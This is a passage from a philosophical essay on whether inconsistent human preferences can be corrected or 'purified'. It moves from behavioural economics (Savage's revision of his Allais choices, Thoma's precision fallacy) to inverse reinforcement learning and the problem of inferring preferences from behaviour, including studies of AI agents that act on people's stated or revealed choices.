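They doubt that people have such an inner agent. Kahneman had already pointed out that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, and the economists who rely on latent preferences do not give one. We can't assume that System 2, the slow and reflective kind of thinking, is the inner agent and that the fast and automatic System 1 is the shell. System 2 evolved later, and Kahneman describes it as supporting System 1 when System 1 runs into difficulty, which doesn't show that System 2 could produce a full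 set of consistent preferences by itself.

In *The precision fallacy*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2026) points out another odd consequence of assuming that people have a settled ranking inside them. At least some of their inconsistent choices would then show weakness of will, because they would go against the person's own better judgement. Weakness of will does happen, but someone who favours a flat near a park one day and rents one near the office the next, after an annoying commute, need not have been weak-willed on either day.

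The main thought experiment in this critique is about Joe, who takes whichever dessert is in front, and an improved version of him, whom Infante and colleagues call SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could calculate the correct choice if some formula combined health and enjoyment into a single answer, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. Without such a formula, he may find neither dessert better overall, and then taking the one in front would not be a mistake.

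A defender of purification could reply that a rational person must rank every pair of options, and might cite the money pump, the series of trades that leaves an inconsistent person poorer. But people can avoid money pumps without ranking everything, for instance by refusing every trade. And if rationality did require a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. The cafeteria director might have no way of knowing which preference he would make up, and it would be strange to say that Joe had it all along.

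Infante and colleagues stipulate that SuperReasoner can't rank cake and fruit, and argue only that this involves no contradiction. Their argument doesn't prove that any real customer lacks a preference between the two, but it does show that removing someone's errors need not leave a consistent ranking. A planner who says that it does in a particular case needs evidence about that case.

### Correcting oneself and being corrected

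The statistician Leonard Savage once purified his own preferences. The economist Maurice Allais had presented him with two choices between gambles, and Savage later restated them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
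| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Asked to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, many people take the certain $500,000. Between Gambles 3 and 4, many take the larger prize. Savage did the same, although these choices together violate expected utility theory, which he had helped to found. Writing u for the value of a prize, and setting u(nothing) at 0, he could prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 only if

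0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000).

His preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 required the opposite inequality, as the table shows. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so on his theory they shouldn't affect his preference. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4.

Savage decided that he had to give up one of his preferences. To find out which, he asked himself whether he would trade a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He felt that he had "corrected an error", though he admitted that his original choices still attracted him.

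Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what Savage did, but they doubt that he found the one right answer. His extra question gave him one more inclination, which he happened to trust more than the others. Someone more confident in their preference for Gamble 4 could have given up their preference for Gamble 1 instead and been just as consistent. Thoma notes that one of these revisions produces more risk-averse preferences than the other. She hypothesizes that often no psychological fact about a person determines which revision better reflects that person's attitude to risk.

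Even if there was no such fact about Savage, his revision still counts because he made it. He accepted the theory, thought again about the gambles and adopted a new preference, so anyone who later gave him Gamble 3 would be giving him what he preferred. But a colleague who had swapped Savage's Gamble 4 for Gamble 3 before Savage reconsidered, on the grounds that his preferences were inconsistent, would at best have been predicting how Savage would change his mind. The inconsistency gave the colleague no more reason to override Savage's preference for Gamble 4 than his preference for Gamble 1.

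A planner using Bleichrodt's method would be in the colleague's position. In prospect theory, people choose Gambles 1 and 4 because the difference between a 99 per cent chance and certainty feels bigger than the difference between 10 and 11 per cent. The method treats this as an error to correct. But these people have just heard the probabilities, and Infante and colleagues expect they could repeat them correctly if asked. They choose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, which is different from having them. They would have miscalculated only if they had been trying to calculate expected utility.

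If a planner corrects people and then asks for their approval, their answer may depend on how the choice was last presented to them. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* gives an example. A doctor draws a patient's attention to the benefits of an operation, and the patient, Thomas, agrees to have it, thinking he is making the right decision. Shortly before the operation, he looks at a medical website that presents the choice in the opposite way, and now he may wish he had refused. If Thomas would approve of whichever decision he had last heard presented favourably, his approval doesn't show that the doctor found his true preference.

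Savage had both descriptions of the gambles in front of him when he decided. *The view from manywhere* proposes that economists who study inconsistent preferences should focus less on measuring a person's welfare and more on her ability to confront the different judgements she may make about it. Thomas's doctor could help him do this by describing the operation both ways before asking him to decide. Thomas might still waver, but the doctor would then know it and wouldn't mistake his last answer for a settled preference.

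### Fitting the person to the model

Infante and colleagues suggest that the physician is regularising data rather than recovering her patient's preferences. That is, she adjusts the data until it fits the model she wants to use. They compare her to an economist whose model of unemployment gives every job seeker one home. Some real job seekers have two homes and others have none, so the economist has to assign each of them one. This may be sensible, but it doesn't show where they really live. Similarly, the physician may reasonably decide that her choices for the patient should follow expected utility theory, and adjust the patient's answers to fit. Infante and colleagues object only if she claims that the result was in the patient's mind.

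This is close to the conclusion that respecting someone's autonomy means honouring somebody's model of her. The physician acts on a ranking that the patient never gave, and that the physician has altered to fit a theory the patient may never have heard of. If purification can do no more than this when preferences are inconsistent, the planner is following a proxy model in those cases.

But Infante and colleagues want economists to stop presenting such models as people's real preferences, and they do not infer that following the model respects the patient. One of them, Sugden, has proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people instead. The physician's model does draw on the patient, since it takes the values of the outcomes from her answers. If she dreads paralysis far more than pain, the corrected model will normally reflect that. The physician's theory supplies only the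 corrections, so how much of the final decision comes from the patient depends on how much difference they make. In the example of the operation with an 80 per cent chance of success, the corrections reversed the decision.

### Mistakes by a person's own standards

Hausman denies that purification needs an inner rational agent. In a reply to Infante and colleagues, he describes someone who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but sometimes binges anyway and regrets it immediately. It seems uncontroversial that she would not binge if she were fully rational. To say so, we need to know about her concern for her health, her beliefs and her regret, all of which she really has, but we don't need to suppose that a perfect reasoner inside her has been overruled.

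Hausman's reply works well for the woman who binged because her lasting concern for her health makes the binge look like a mistake by her own standards. Her regret alone would make a weaker case, because a feeling just after a binge can be as short-lived as the craving before it. Joe feels no regret, and nobody has said that he has a lasting aim that favours the fruit, so his case lacks the details the reply depends on.

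Neither side persuaded the other, and the philosopher Lukas Beck (2022) tries to break the deadlock in *The Econ within or the Econ above* by defining purified preferences. He distinguishes two ideas of rationality. Under the first, a person is rational if she arrived at her attitudes by reasoning correctly. The second, which he calls structural rationality, requires only that her attitudes fit together, even if she didn't reason her way there, for instance because a friend pointed out the conflicts and suggested how to resolve them. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as the ones she would have if she were structurally rational but her attitudes were otherwise as close as possible to those she has now.

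According to the philosopher John Broome, rationality requires a person to intend a means if she intends an end, believes that the end requires that means, and believes that taking it is up to her. In Beck's version of the case of the woman who binges, she intends to stay healthy and believes both that this requires choosing fruit over cake and that the choice is hers, but she intends to choose the cake. Her attitudes would be coherent if she intended to choose the fruit instead.

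As Beck acknowledges, giving up her intention to stay healthy would also remove the conflict with a single change, and it would make the cake her purified preference. Looking at her other attitudes can often rule this out, since giving up that intention might conflict with many of them. But he grants that several ways of making a person consistent can frequently be equally close to how she is now.

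When that happens, Beck proposes to break the tie with common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. He treats preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, not as what her welfare consists in, so he can add other evidence. This is a reasonable way to estimate what would be good for her, but it doesn't tell us what she prefers, because the deciding fact is about people in general. In Grill's terms, someone who brings her fruit for that reason is acting out of care for her and can't claim to be respecting a preference of hers.

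Thoma thinks that because of this problem, purification fails whenever people's attitudes are vague or indeterminate, whether or not there is an inner agent. She imagines someone choosing between three flats. Flat C is small, with a medium commute, and close to nature. Flat D is medium-sized, with a short commute, but far from nature. Flat E is large, with a long commute, and a medium distance from nature. If the person prefers whichever flat is better in more respects, they will choose D over C, E over D, and C over E.

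Thoma grants that rationality requires the person choosing a flat to break this circle. She could give up any one of the three preferences, and if she has never settled how much commuting a bigger flat is worth, her desires may not determine which. The "precision fallacy" is to conclude that because she ought to have precise preferences, there must already be a precise measure of her welfare. Until she settles the matter, there may be no fact about which flat is best by her own standards. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the fallacy because their method can leave the flats unranked. Thoma doesn't claim that all inconsistency comes from unsettled trade-offs like this one, and she doesn't estimate how much does.

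Whether we should correct an inconsistent choice therefore depends on why the person made it. Abrahamson (2023), in *Permissible preference purification*, accepts that true preferences may sometimes depend on context, but argues that economists should not give up on them and should instead find the source of each context-dependent choice, which determines whether correcting it is permissible. At the dessert counter, the host would have to find out why position matters to her guest. If he takes the front dessert because he can't see the other one, she can help by showing him both. If he thinks the front one is fresher and cares about that, he has a context-dependent preference that she should leave alone, unless he is wrong about the freshness. If he has no ranking and simply takes what is nearest, he hasn't made a mistake, and he has no true preference between the desserts for her to recover.

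Fumagalli offers the most optimistic reply. He defends the view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her informed preferences, the ones she can form with accurate information and careful judgement. He doesn't require her to have full information or perfect consistency. Like Beck, he says these conditions apply to the preferences themselves, so nobody has to suppose that an inner agent produced them. He also thinks inconsistency in people's choices rarely prevents economists from reconstructing their informed preferences. Economists can work from the choices that are consistent with one another, use eye-tracking to check whether people looked at all the options, and ask factual questions to test whether people understood them.

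Such checks are good at finding mistakes like the energy customer's. They are less helpful with Thoma's flat-hunter, who may have considered and understood everything. Fumagalli points to evidence that people tend to find transitivity compelling and are willing to revise intransitive choices once they notice them. This supports the idea that consistency is people's own standard, not one imposed by economists. But being willing to remove a conflict doesn't determine in advance how to remove it, as Savage's case shows.

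Critics such as Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman say that the right way to weigh costs against benefits is "unavoidably subjective", so an outsider can't work it out. Fumagalli answers that this seems to assume that how well someone's life goes depends only on her own judgements and attitudes, a view he considers open to serious objections. That may be a good answer to the question of what would make her better off. But to find out what she prefers, we need to know how she weighs the costs and benefits herself, so Rizzo and Whitman's objection stands wherever she hasn't weighed them.

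Fumagalli's most useful suggestion is that economists can often identify a range for a preference they can't determine exactly. Suppose a student values a mug at $3 or $7, depending on the wording of the question. Either way, she would rather have the mug than $2, and would rather have $8 than the mug. Her ranking depends on the wording only for amounts between $3 and $7.

The physician can use limits in the same way. At face value, her patient's answer means that the patient would want an operation only if it had at least a 90 per cent chance of success. The correction lowers this to 70 per cent. If the real chance is 95 per cent, the physician should operate whichever figure is right, and if it is 60 per cent, she should not, so in these cases she doesn't have to decide whether to accept the correction. At 80 per cent, she should operate only if the corrected figure is right. If she uses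 that figure only because expected utility theory is her own standard for decisions, she is making the choice rather than the patient.

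## Can preferences be read off what a person does and says?

The physician's correction depended on a theory about how her patient's answers go wrong, and a different theory would have given a different ranking. If she could watch every decision the patient ever made, perhaps she could learn which theory is right and work out both the preferences and the mistakes. Computer scientists have studied this possibility closely because they would like machines to learn what people want by observing them.

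Their main method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. That function then serves as a proxy for her preferences.

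To get started, researchers have to assume something about how well people choose. They often assume that a person picks better options more often but sometimes slips at random. If a diner chooses between fruit and cake, the assumption is that

P(fruit) / P(cake) = e^(β × (value of fruit − value of cake)),

where β measures how reliably he picks the dessert he values more. Suppose he takes the fruit three times out of four. The left side is then 3, so β times the difference in value must be about 1.1. If β is 1, he values the fruit 1.1 units more than the cake, and if β is 2, only 0.55 units more. Researchers assume that β isn't negative. If it were −1, the same choices would mean that he values the cake more and usually takes the wrong plate.

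### Two unknowns and one observation

It may seem perverse to suppose that someone usually takes the wrong plate, but his behaviour can't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns what she wants into what she does, so it contains all her reasoning and all her biases. Her policy, π, specifies what she would do in every situation. The three are related by

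p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows a person's whole policy, π, so he can predict everything she will do and has nothing more to learn by watching her. He still can't work out her reward function, R, because for any reward function there is a planner (a way of turning reward functions into policies) that ignores it and produces π anyway.

The guest who takes whichever dessert is in front has a very short policy. At least three pairs of planner and reward function produce it:

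| Planner | Reward for the front dessert | Reward for the back dessert | What the guest is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | He wants the front dessert and gets it |
| Perfectly anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | He wants the back dessert and never gets it |
| Indifferent: takes the front dessert whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | He doesn't care and acts out of habit |

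Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate. A more natural account might be that the guest has a favourite dessert but reaches for whatever is nearest. Two versions of this account fit his behaviour equally well: he prefers fruit and makes a mistake whenever the cake is in front, or he prefers cake and makes a mistake whenever the fruit is.

Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change the person's ranking. Several reward functions may fit what a rational person does in one setting, but researchers can tell them apart by watching her in others. More watching can't help here, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every setting. A wrong guess can also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible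 loss.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so we might expect them to need long programs.

Anyone who has a program for one pair of planner and reward function can easily turn it into a program for a degenerate pair. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy. A few more lines can then define a new reward function, which gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a new planner that chooses the highest reward. Together these are the perfectly rational pair. Since this works for any starting pair, including the shortest, the rational pair is at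 most a few lines longer than the shortest pair. The same is true of the other two degenerate pairs.

Reversing a person's preferences is even easier. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length. So even if a rule excluded all three degenerate pairs, we still could not use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

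Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable pair would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation, such as how much irrelevant digits affect the price someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding. These are good reasons to think a reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and a reasonable pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, it would be only a few lines shorter than the degenerate pairs.

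All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to predict the guest can use whichever pair is convenient. Similarly, nobody worries that a physicist could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, because the predictions would be the same. But the guest's host wants to help him, so she needs to know which pair is right. She should bring him the front dessert if he is perfectly rational and the back one if he is perfectly anti-rational. Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, urges researchers who infer goals from behaviour to pay particular attention to how they model mistakes, and to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one they are learning from.

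### What the theorem leaves open

People judge each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't derive from behaviour alone. One might be that people are at least weakly rational, and another that letting irrelevant digits affect a price is a mistake. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) complains that readers tend to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant or take it to mean that nobody can know anything. The theorem shows that an observer has to add some assumption about error, but some assumptions can still be better than others.

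The theorem also concerns only what a person does or would do, and there can be other evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Two opposite aims could explain her call. She could want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she could want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose.

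If Alice were a computer program, we might find the answer by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. We would have to know that the number labelled as her chance of winning really represented it, but a human brain has no labels. Still, the two Alices want different things even though they act alike, so a preference may exist even when behaviour doesn't determine it.

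Knowing how an agent works inside doesn't always reveal what it wants. In an informal post about the same result, Armstrong describes a machine whose whole program is to press one button until somebody flips a switch, then press another button until somebody flips the switch again. The switch might override what the machine wants, free it to do what it wants, or change what it wants, and nothing in the program favours one of these descriptions. Armstrong begins the post by claiming that humans "have no values" unless we make strong assumptions about their rationality. This claim is closer to the existence version of the argument, and it goes beyond the theorem, which shows only that behaviour fits many sets of values. Whether a preference attributed using such assumptions can be real is a further question.

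People also disagree about how much must be assumed to infer preferences from behavior. A commenter on Armstrong's post wrote that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this was enough to reject the account of him as perfectly anti-rational, and that a few more tests like it would remove most of the harmful possibilities. Armstrong replied that any particular account is easy to reject but a vast number would remain, and that ruling out enough of them would amount to writing out the person's preferences by hand. Neither could say how many tests would be enough.

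In his 2020 post, Armstrong considers whether a few labelled examples could teach a machine to tell preferences from biases. If they taught it roughly what the two categories are, it could learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. But preferences and biases may be too entangled for a few examples to separate. He thinks the effect of irrelevant digits on prices, for instance, is formally very close to a matter of taste. In that case, psychology papers wouldn't help, because a machine that didn't already know what a preference was would treat them as more human behaviour to predict.

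### Building in particular mistakes

One way to add assumptions is to specify which mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt, motivated by cases like someone who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. If we treated his mistakes as random slips, we would conclude that he prefers to smoke, since nobody slips at random every day.

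Evans and colleagues allowed for errors caused by false beliefs and by a pull towards whatever is available soon. They modelled the second with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly. If a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value, then $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so he would rather wait for the $110, until the thirtieth day comes and he changes his mind and takes the $100.

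They applied this to a character walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. In one episode he takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If he had simply wanted doughnuts, he would probably have gone to another branch that was closer to where he started. The model's best explanation, apart from a lot of random error, is that he preferred the café and failed to foresee the temptation. On this explanation, he preferred the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to walk past the doughnut shop.

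In another test, the character ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, when he took a long detour that avoided the shop. A model without temptation would imply that he preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 59 per cent that he preferred the café. When the researchers showed the same three episodes to 50 people, 54 per cent thought he preferred the café.

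That is 27 people out of 50, so the human judges were nearly evenly split. The two figures also measure different things: 59 per cent is the model's confidence, and 54 per cent is the share of people who gave a particular answer. The experiment does support the claim that people don't just assume that someone likes best whatever he chooses most often. But agreement with human judges shows only that the model makes similar assumptions to theirs. The character is a drawing, so nobody could check what he really wanted, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard. Their model also takes his preference to be what he would want if delay made no difference. Someone who thinks people's real wishes are the ones they have when lunch is near could use the same equations and reach the opposite conclusion.

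A person's mistakes can even help us infer their preferences, if we know which mistakes they make. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a character near a hole who can choose between two rewards. A rational character would move away from the hole no matter which reward he preferred, so we couldn't infer his preference from his behaviour. An overoptimistic character takes the risk and heads for the reward he prefers, which reveals his preference.

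*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for people who are still discovering what they like, such as a viewer trying out film genres. It compares two assumptions about such a person's choices. If she ends up doing about as well, on average, as if she had always chosen the best option, an observer can learn which option is best by guessing that it is the last one she chose, but no method can reliably recover how much she values the others. If she instead keeps making the random slips described earlier, and the observer knows her β, he can estimate those values too, because she chooses a slightly worse film more often than a much worse one. The observer can't choose between these assumptions for convenience, because what he can learn depends on which one is true.

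These methods give an answer even when their assumptions are false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if a person doesn't choose in the way the researcher assumed, the inferred reward function is still well defined but may not be hers. A precise answer isn't better evidence of her preferences either. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers can recover a reward function exactly if they already know of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation, but they can't learn this from the person's choices.

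### Using what else a person values

Another approach is to look at how a person's values fit together. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If we know he hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely.

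De Font-Reaulx argues that people value many things because they lead to others, so we can infer one value from another without waiting for the person to act on it. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably values his health. In a simple case, the value of an outcome is the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Then being vaccinated is worth

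(0.05 × −100) − (0.20 × −100) = 15.

Miriam got the injection because she wants to avoid flu. An observer who saw her get it might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and so offer her more injections. Knowing her reason can prevent this misunderstanding.

This method can correct particular mistakes, but the theorem still applies. If we reverse all of Miriam's values, having flu is worth 100 and being vaccinated is worth −15. Her values still fit together perfectly, and a perfectly anti-rational Miriam would still get the injection. We rule this out by assuming that people generally act to get what they want. That assumption is very plausible, but we don't learn it from how her values fit together.

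The method also works better when a person's values all favor the same option than when they conflict. The cousin's health and comfort both count against the scorpion, so we needn't know how he weighs them. To choose between fruit and cake for the guest, we would have to know how much enjoyment makes up for a given loss of health to him. De Font-Reaulx represents each outcome's value by a single number, which assumes that there is a definite amount. He also leaves open what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because he thinks smoking is harmless.

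### One person, two models

Asking might be the simplest way to find out what someone prefers. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared asking people with watching what they choose. In the study, 267 adults in the United States made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and could look back at their choices while writing. The agents' decisions could determine the person's bonus, which gave them a reason to write good instructions. The study used the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 to create two agents for each person. One had only the 13 choices, and the other had only the written instructions. Both agents then predicted the person's choices between 13 new pairs. The participants made those choices themselves, without knowing that they would be used to test the agents.

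Agents that saw a person's past choices predicted 74 per cent of new choices correctly, and agents that read the person's written instructions predicted 71 per cent. An agent that knew nothing about the person got 65 per cent right, so neither kind of information added much. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions. Although past choices worked better on average, the instructions worked better for 28 per cent of people.

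The averages are close, but the two agents built for the same person disagreed on 25 per cent of the questions. Since each question had only two possible answers, we can use the rounded figures to work out how often each agent was right:

| | Instructions agent right | Instructions agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices agent right** | 60% | 14% |
| **Choices agent wrong** | 11% | 15% |

The agent that had seen choices was right 80 per cent of the time when the agents agreed, but only 56 per cent of the time when they disagreed, a little better than tossing a coin.

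People may still have preferences on the questions where their two agents disagree, because two poor accounts of the same preferences can differ. Many of the instructions were uninformative. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from their 13 choices, an agent using that description got 73 per cent right. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own instructions averaged only 239.

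Some of the disagreement may arise because people write down principles that they believe in but don't always follow. Ellis and Huang counted how often each person's choices showed patterns like Allais's, which violate expected utility theory. The agent that had seen choices had no significant lead among people who never showed these patterns, and its lead was about six percentage points larger among those who showed them at every opportunity. Ellis and Huang suggest that the latter group's preferences are more complicated and so harder to put into words. But some of that group may have written down such a principle. If Savage had taken part before he reconsidered, an agent following his own theory would have picked Gamble 3 where he picked Gamble 4, which would have counted as an error.

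The test therefore makes its own normative assumption, that a person's new choices show what they prefer. This is reasonable for small lotteries, where few people would disown their choices, but it would be less reasonable for the smoker who wants to quit. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes what they say differ from what they do.

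A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post hoped to use such differences to identify bias. People often approve of one thing and do another, and if their preferences are the same in both cases, any difference must be bias. Ellis and Huang's results suggest that this would be hard in practice, since much of the difference between their agents came from poor writing. Even a clean comparison would show only that there was a bias, not whether it affected what the person said or what they did.

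The result also depends on which company's model the agent uses. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both a participant's choices and their instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, a model from another company, did so 49 per cent of the time in its own cases of conflict. Participants also chose which of their two agents should act for them. When one agent was more accurate, they picked it 56 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

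These findings support the claim that anyone who acts on a proxy model is relying partly on decisions made by whoever built it. They fit less well with the claim that respecting a person just means honouring a model of her. If that were so, either agent would do equally well, and neither could make a mistake. Participants had reason to care which agent acted for them because an agent could pick a lottery they didn't want. An agent that had both models could act alone on the questions where they agreed and ask the person about the rest. Even where the models agreed, it would still go against her own choice about one time in five.

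## Can a preference be real if it is made on the spot or attributed by others?

An AI agent that picks a lottery for someone can pick the wrong one only if the person has a preference about it. Ellis and Huang used the person's own later choice as their standard. But a choice is supposed to be evidence of a preference, and philosophers disagree about what a preference is. Some of their accounts make it much easier than others to claim that a person has none.

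### Causes, dispositions and patterns

On the most demanding view, a preference is an inner state that causes choices. In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) calls one version of this view "industrial-strength Realism" and attributes it to Jerry Fodor, who thinks beliefs and desires are brain structures written in a language of thought. If Fodor is right, the guest at the dessert counter prefers cake when his brain contains the right structure, however he behaves. This view fits the evidence version of the argument, because his host can see only signs of that structure. It also gives the existence version its simplest form, in which the guest has no preference between cake and fruit if his brain contains no structure ranking them.

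If preferences are dispositions, as Guala thinks, a preference can be real without a matching entry in the brain. Someone has a disposition if something about him leads to a certain behaviour in certain circumstances, and it need not be the same thing each time. In Guala's example, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. He refused first because of a gut reaction, then because he remembered the food poisoning and decided against it, and finally out of habit. He preferred not to eat the pizza all three times, although a different mechanism produced each refusal. Guala also attributes preferences to hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when experimenters give them electric shocks.

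A vase is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, and Tony has his preference even when he isn't eating. So a disposition can exist before anyone asks about it, and other people can be mistaken about it. But this account doesn't help much with someone like the guest, whose disposition to take cake depends on the display.

The strictest form of revealed preference theory identifies preferences with choices. Guala (2012), in *Are preferences for real?*, warns that common-sense realism about preferences tends to collapse into this kind of behaviourism, which denies that preferences cause actions. If a preference were only a pattern of choices, nobody could choose against her own preference, and a full record of her choices would include every preference there was to respect. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects three strategies for rehabilitating the theory, though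 he notes that it still has considerable influence among economists.

Dennett takes a position between Fodor's and the behaviourist's. He thinks a preference is a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but that an observer can see it only by interpreting the person as someone who believes and wants things.

### How an interpretation can be wrong

Dennett uses printed dots to explain what he means by a pattern. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to make five black bars, and random noise then changes some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are out of place, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions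 grows, until describing the bars and the exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot.

When we say what a person wants, we describe a pattern in what she does. If you throw a brick at her, she will duck. Anyone who knows that she doesn't want to be hurt can predict this, but nobody could predict it by tracing the light into her eyes and the signals through her nerves. Her brain need not contain a matching entry for each thing we say she wants. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and a person's choices could conform to a ranking that isn't stated anywhere in her brain.

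So an interpreter can be right or wrong even without an inner record to check. Suppose the host believes her guest dislikes cake. She will expect him to leave it on his plate and skip it at parties. If he keeps eating it, she can save her belief only by adding stories, such as that he was being polite or mistook the cake for bread. Dennett thinks such defences can show an interpretation to be "just wrong". In his example, someone insists that a woman believed her gun was empty because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and explains that mistake by a fantasy that itself needs explaining. With enough of these stories, the interpretation is no shorter than a list of everything the person did.

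This test may be too easy to pass. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to explain our sense that the mind is real. A thermostat's behaviour has a pattern too, but few people think it literally wants the room to be warm. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", which lets us attribute thoughts and wants only when doing so brings together episodes that are otherwise dissimilar.

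Tony's refusals meet this condition, since a gut reaction, a memory and a habit have little in common except that each keeps him from eating pepperoni pizza. The guest's choices may not. The description "he takes what is nearest" covers all of them, and adding that he prefers what is nearest explains nothing more unless he would also do something else to get it, such as pay to have the front plate.

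Millhouse (2021) proposes judging whether a physical system really has a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the system as having it. If the pattern is real, a short program could do the interpreting. By this standard, a host who needs a new rule to explain each of a guest's dessert choices is probably supplying the pattern herself.

### When two good interpretations disagree

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis both asked how an interpreter starting from scratch could work out what someone believes, wants and means. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl. The interpreter would still need principles to work out Karl's mind from those facts, for instance that his beliefs and desires should largely make sense of what he does.

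Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation might fit, and it didn't worry him. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson points out that the air can be 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and that this is no reason to think temperature isn't real.

Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed, because good interpretations can differ in more than their units. He imagines Brown and Jones, who have each interpreted a woman named Ella and bet on what she will do next. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, and both bet well. But Jones treats some of what Brown counts as a pattern as noise, so they sometimes bet differently. For example, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones does not. If Brown is right, Jones can write off the loss, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak. Each wins some of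 these bets, and neither can use his losses to improve his interpretation. Dennett concludes that both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to settle which one is what Ella really believes and wants.

This amounts to the existence version, but only for a limited set of questions. Dennett argues only that such a stalemate is possible, and he allows that in many cases one interpretation may eventually account for new evidence better. The stalemate also doesn't affect most of Ella's preferences, since Brown and Jones agree about them. Not every disagreement between models is a stalemate, either. Much of the disagreement between Ellis and Huang's two agents came from poorly written instructions.

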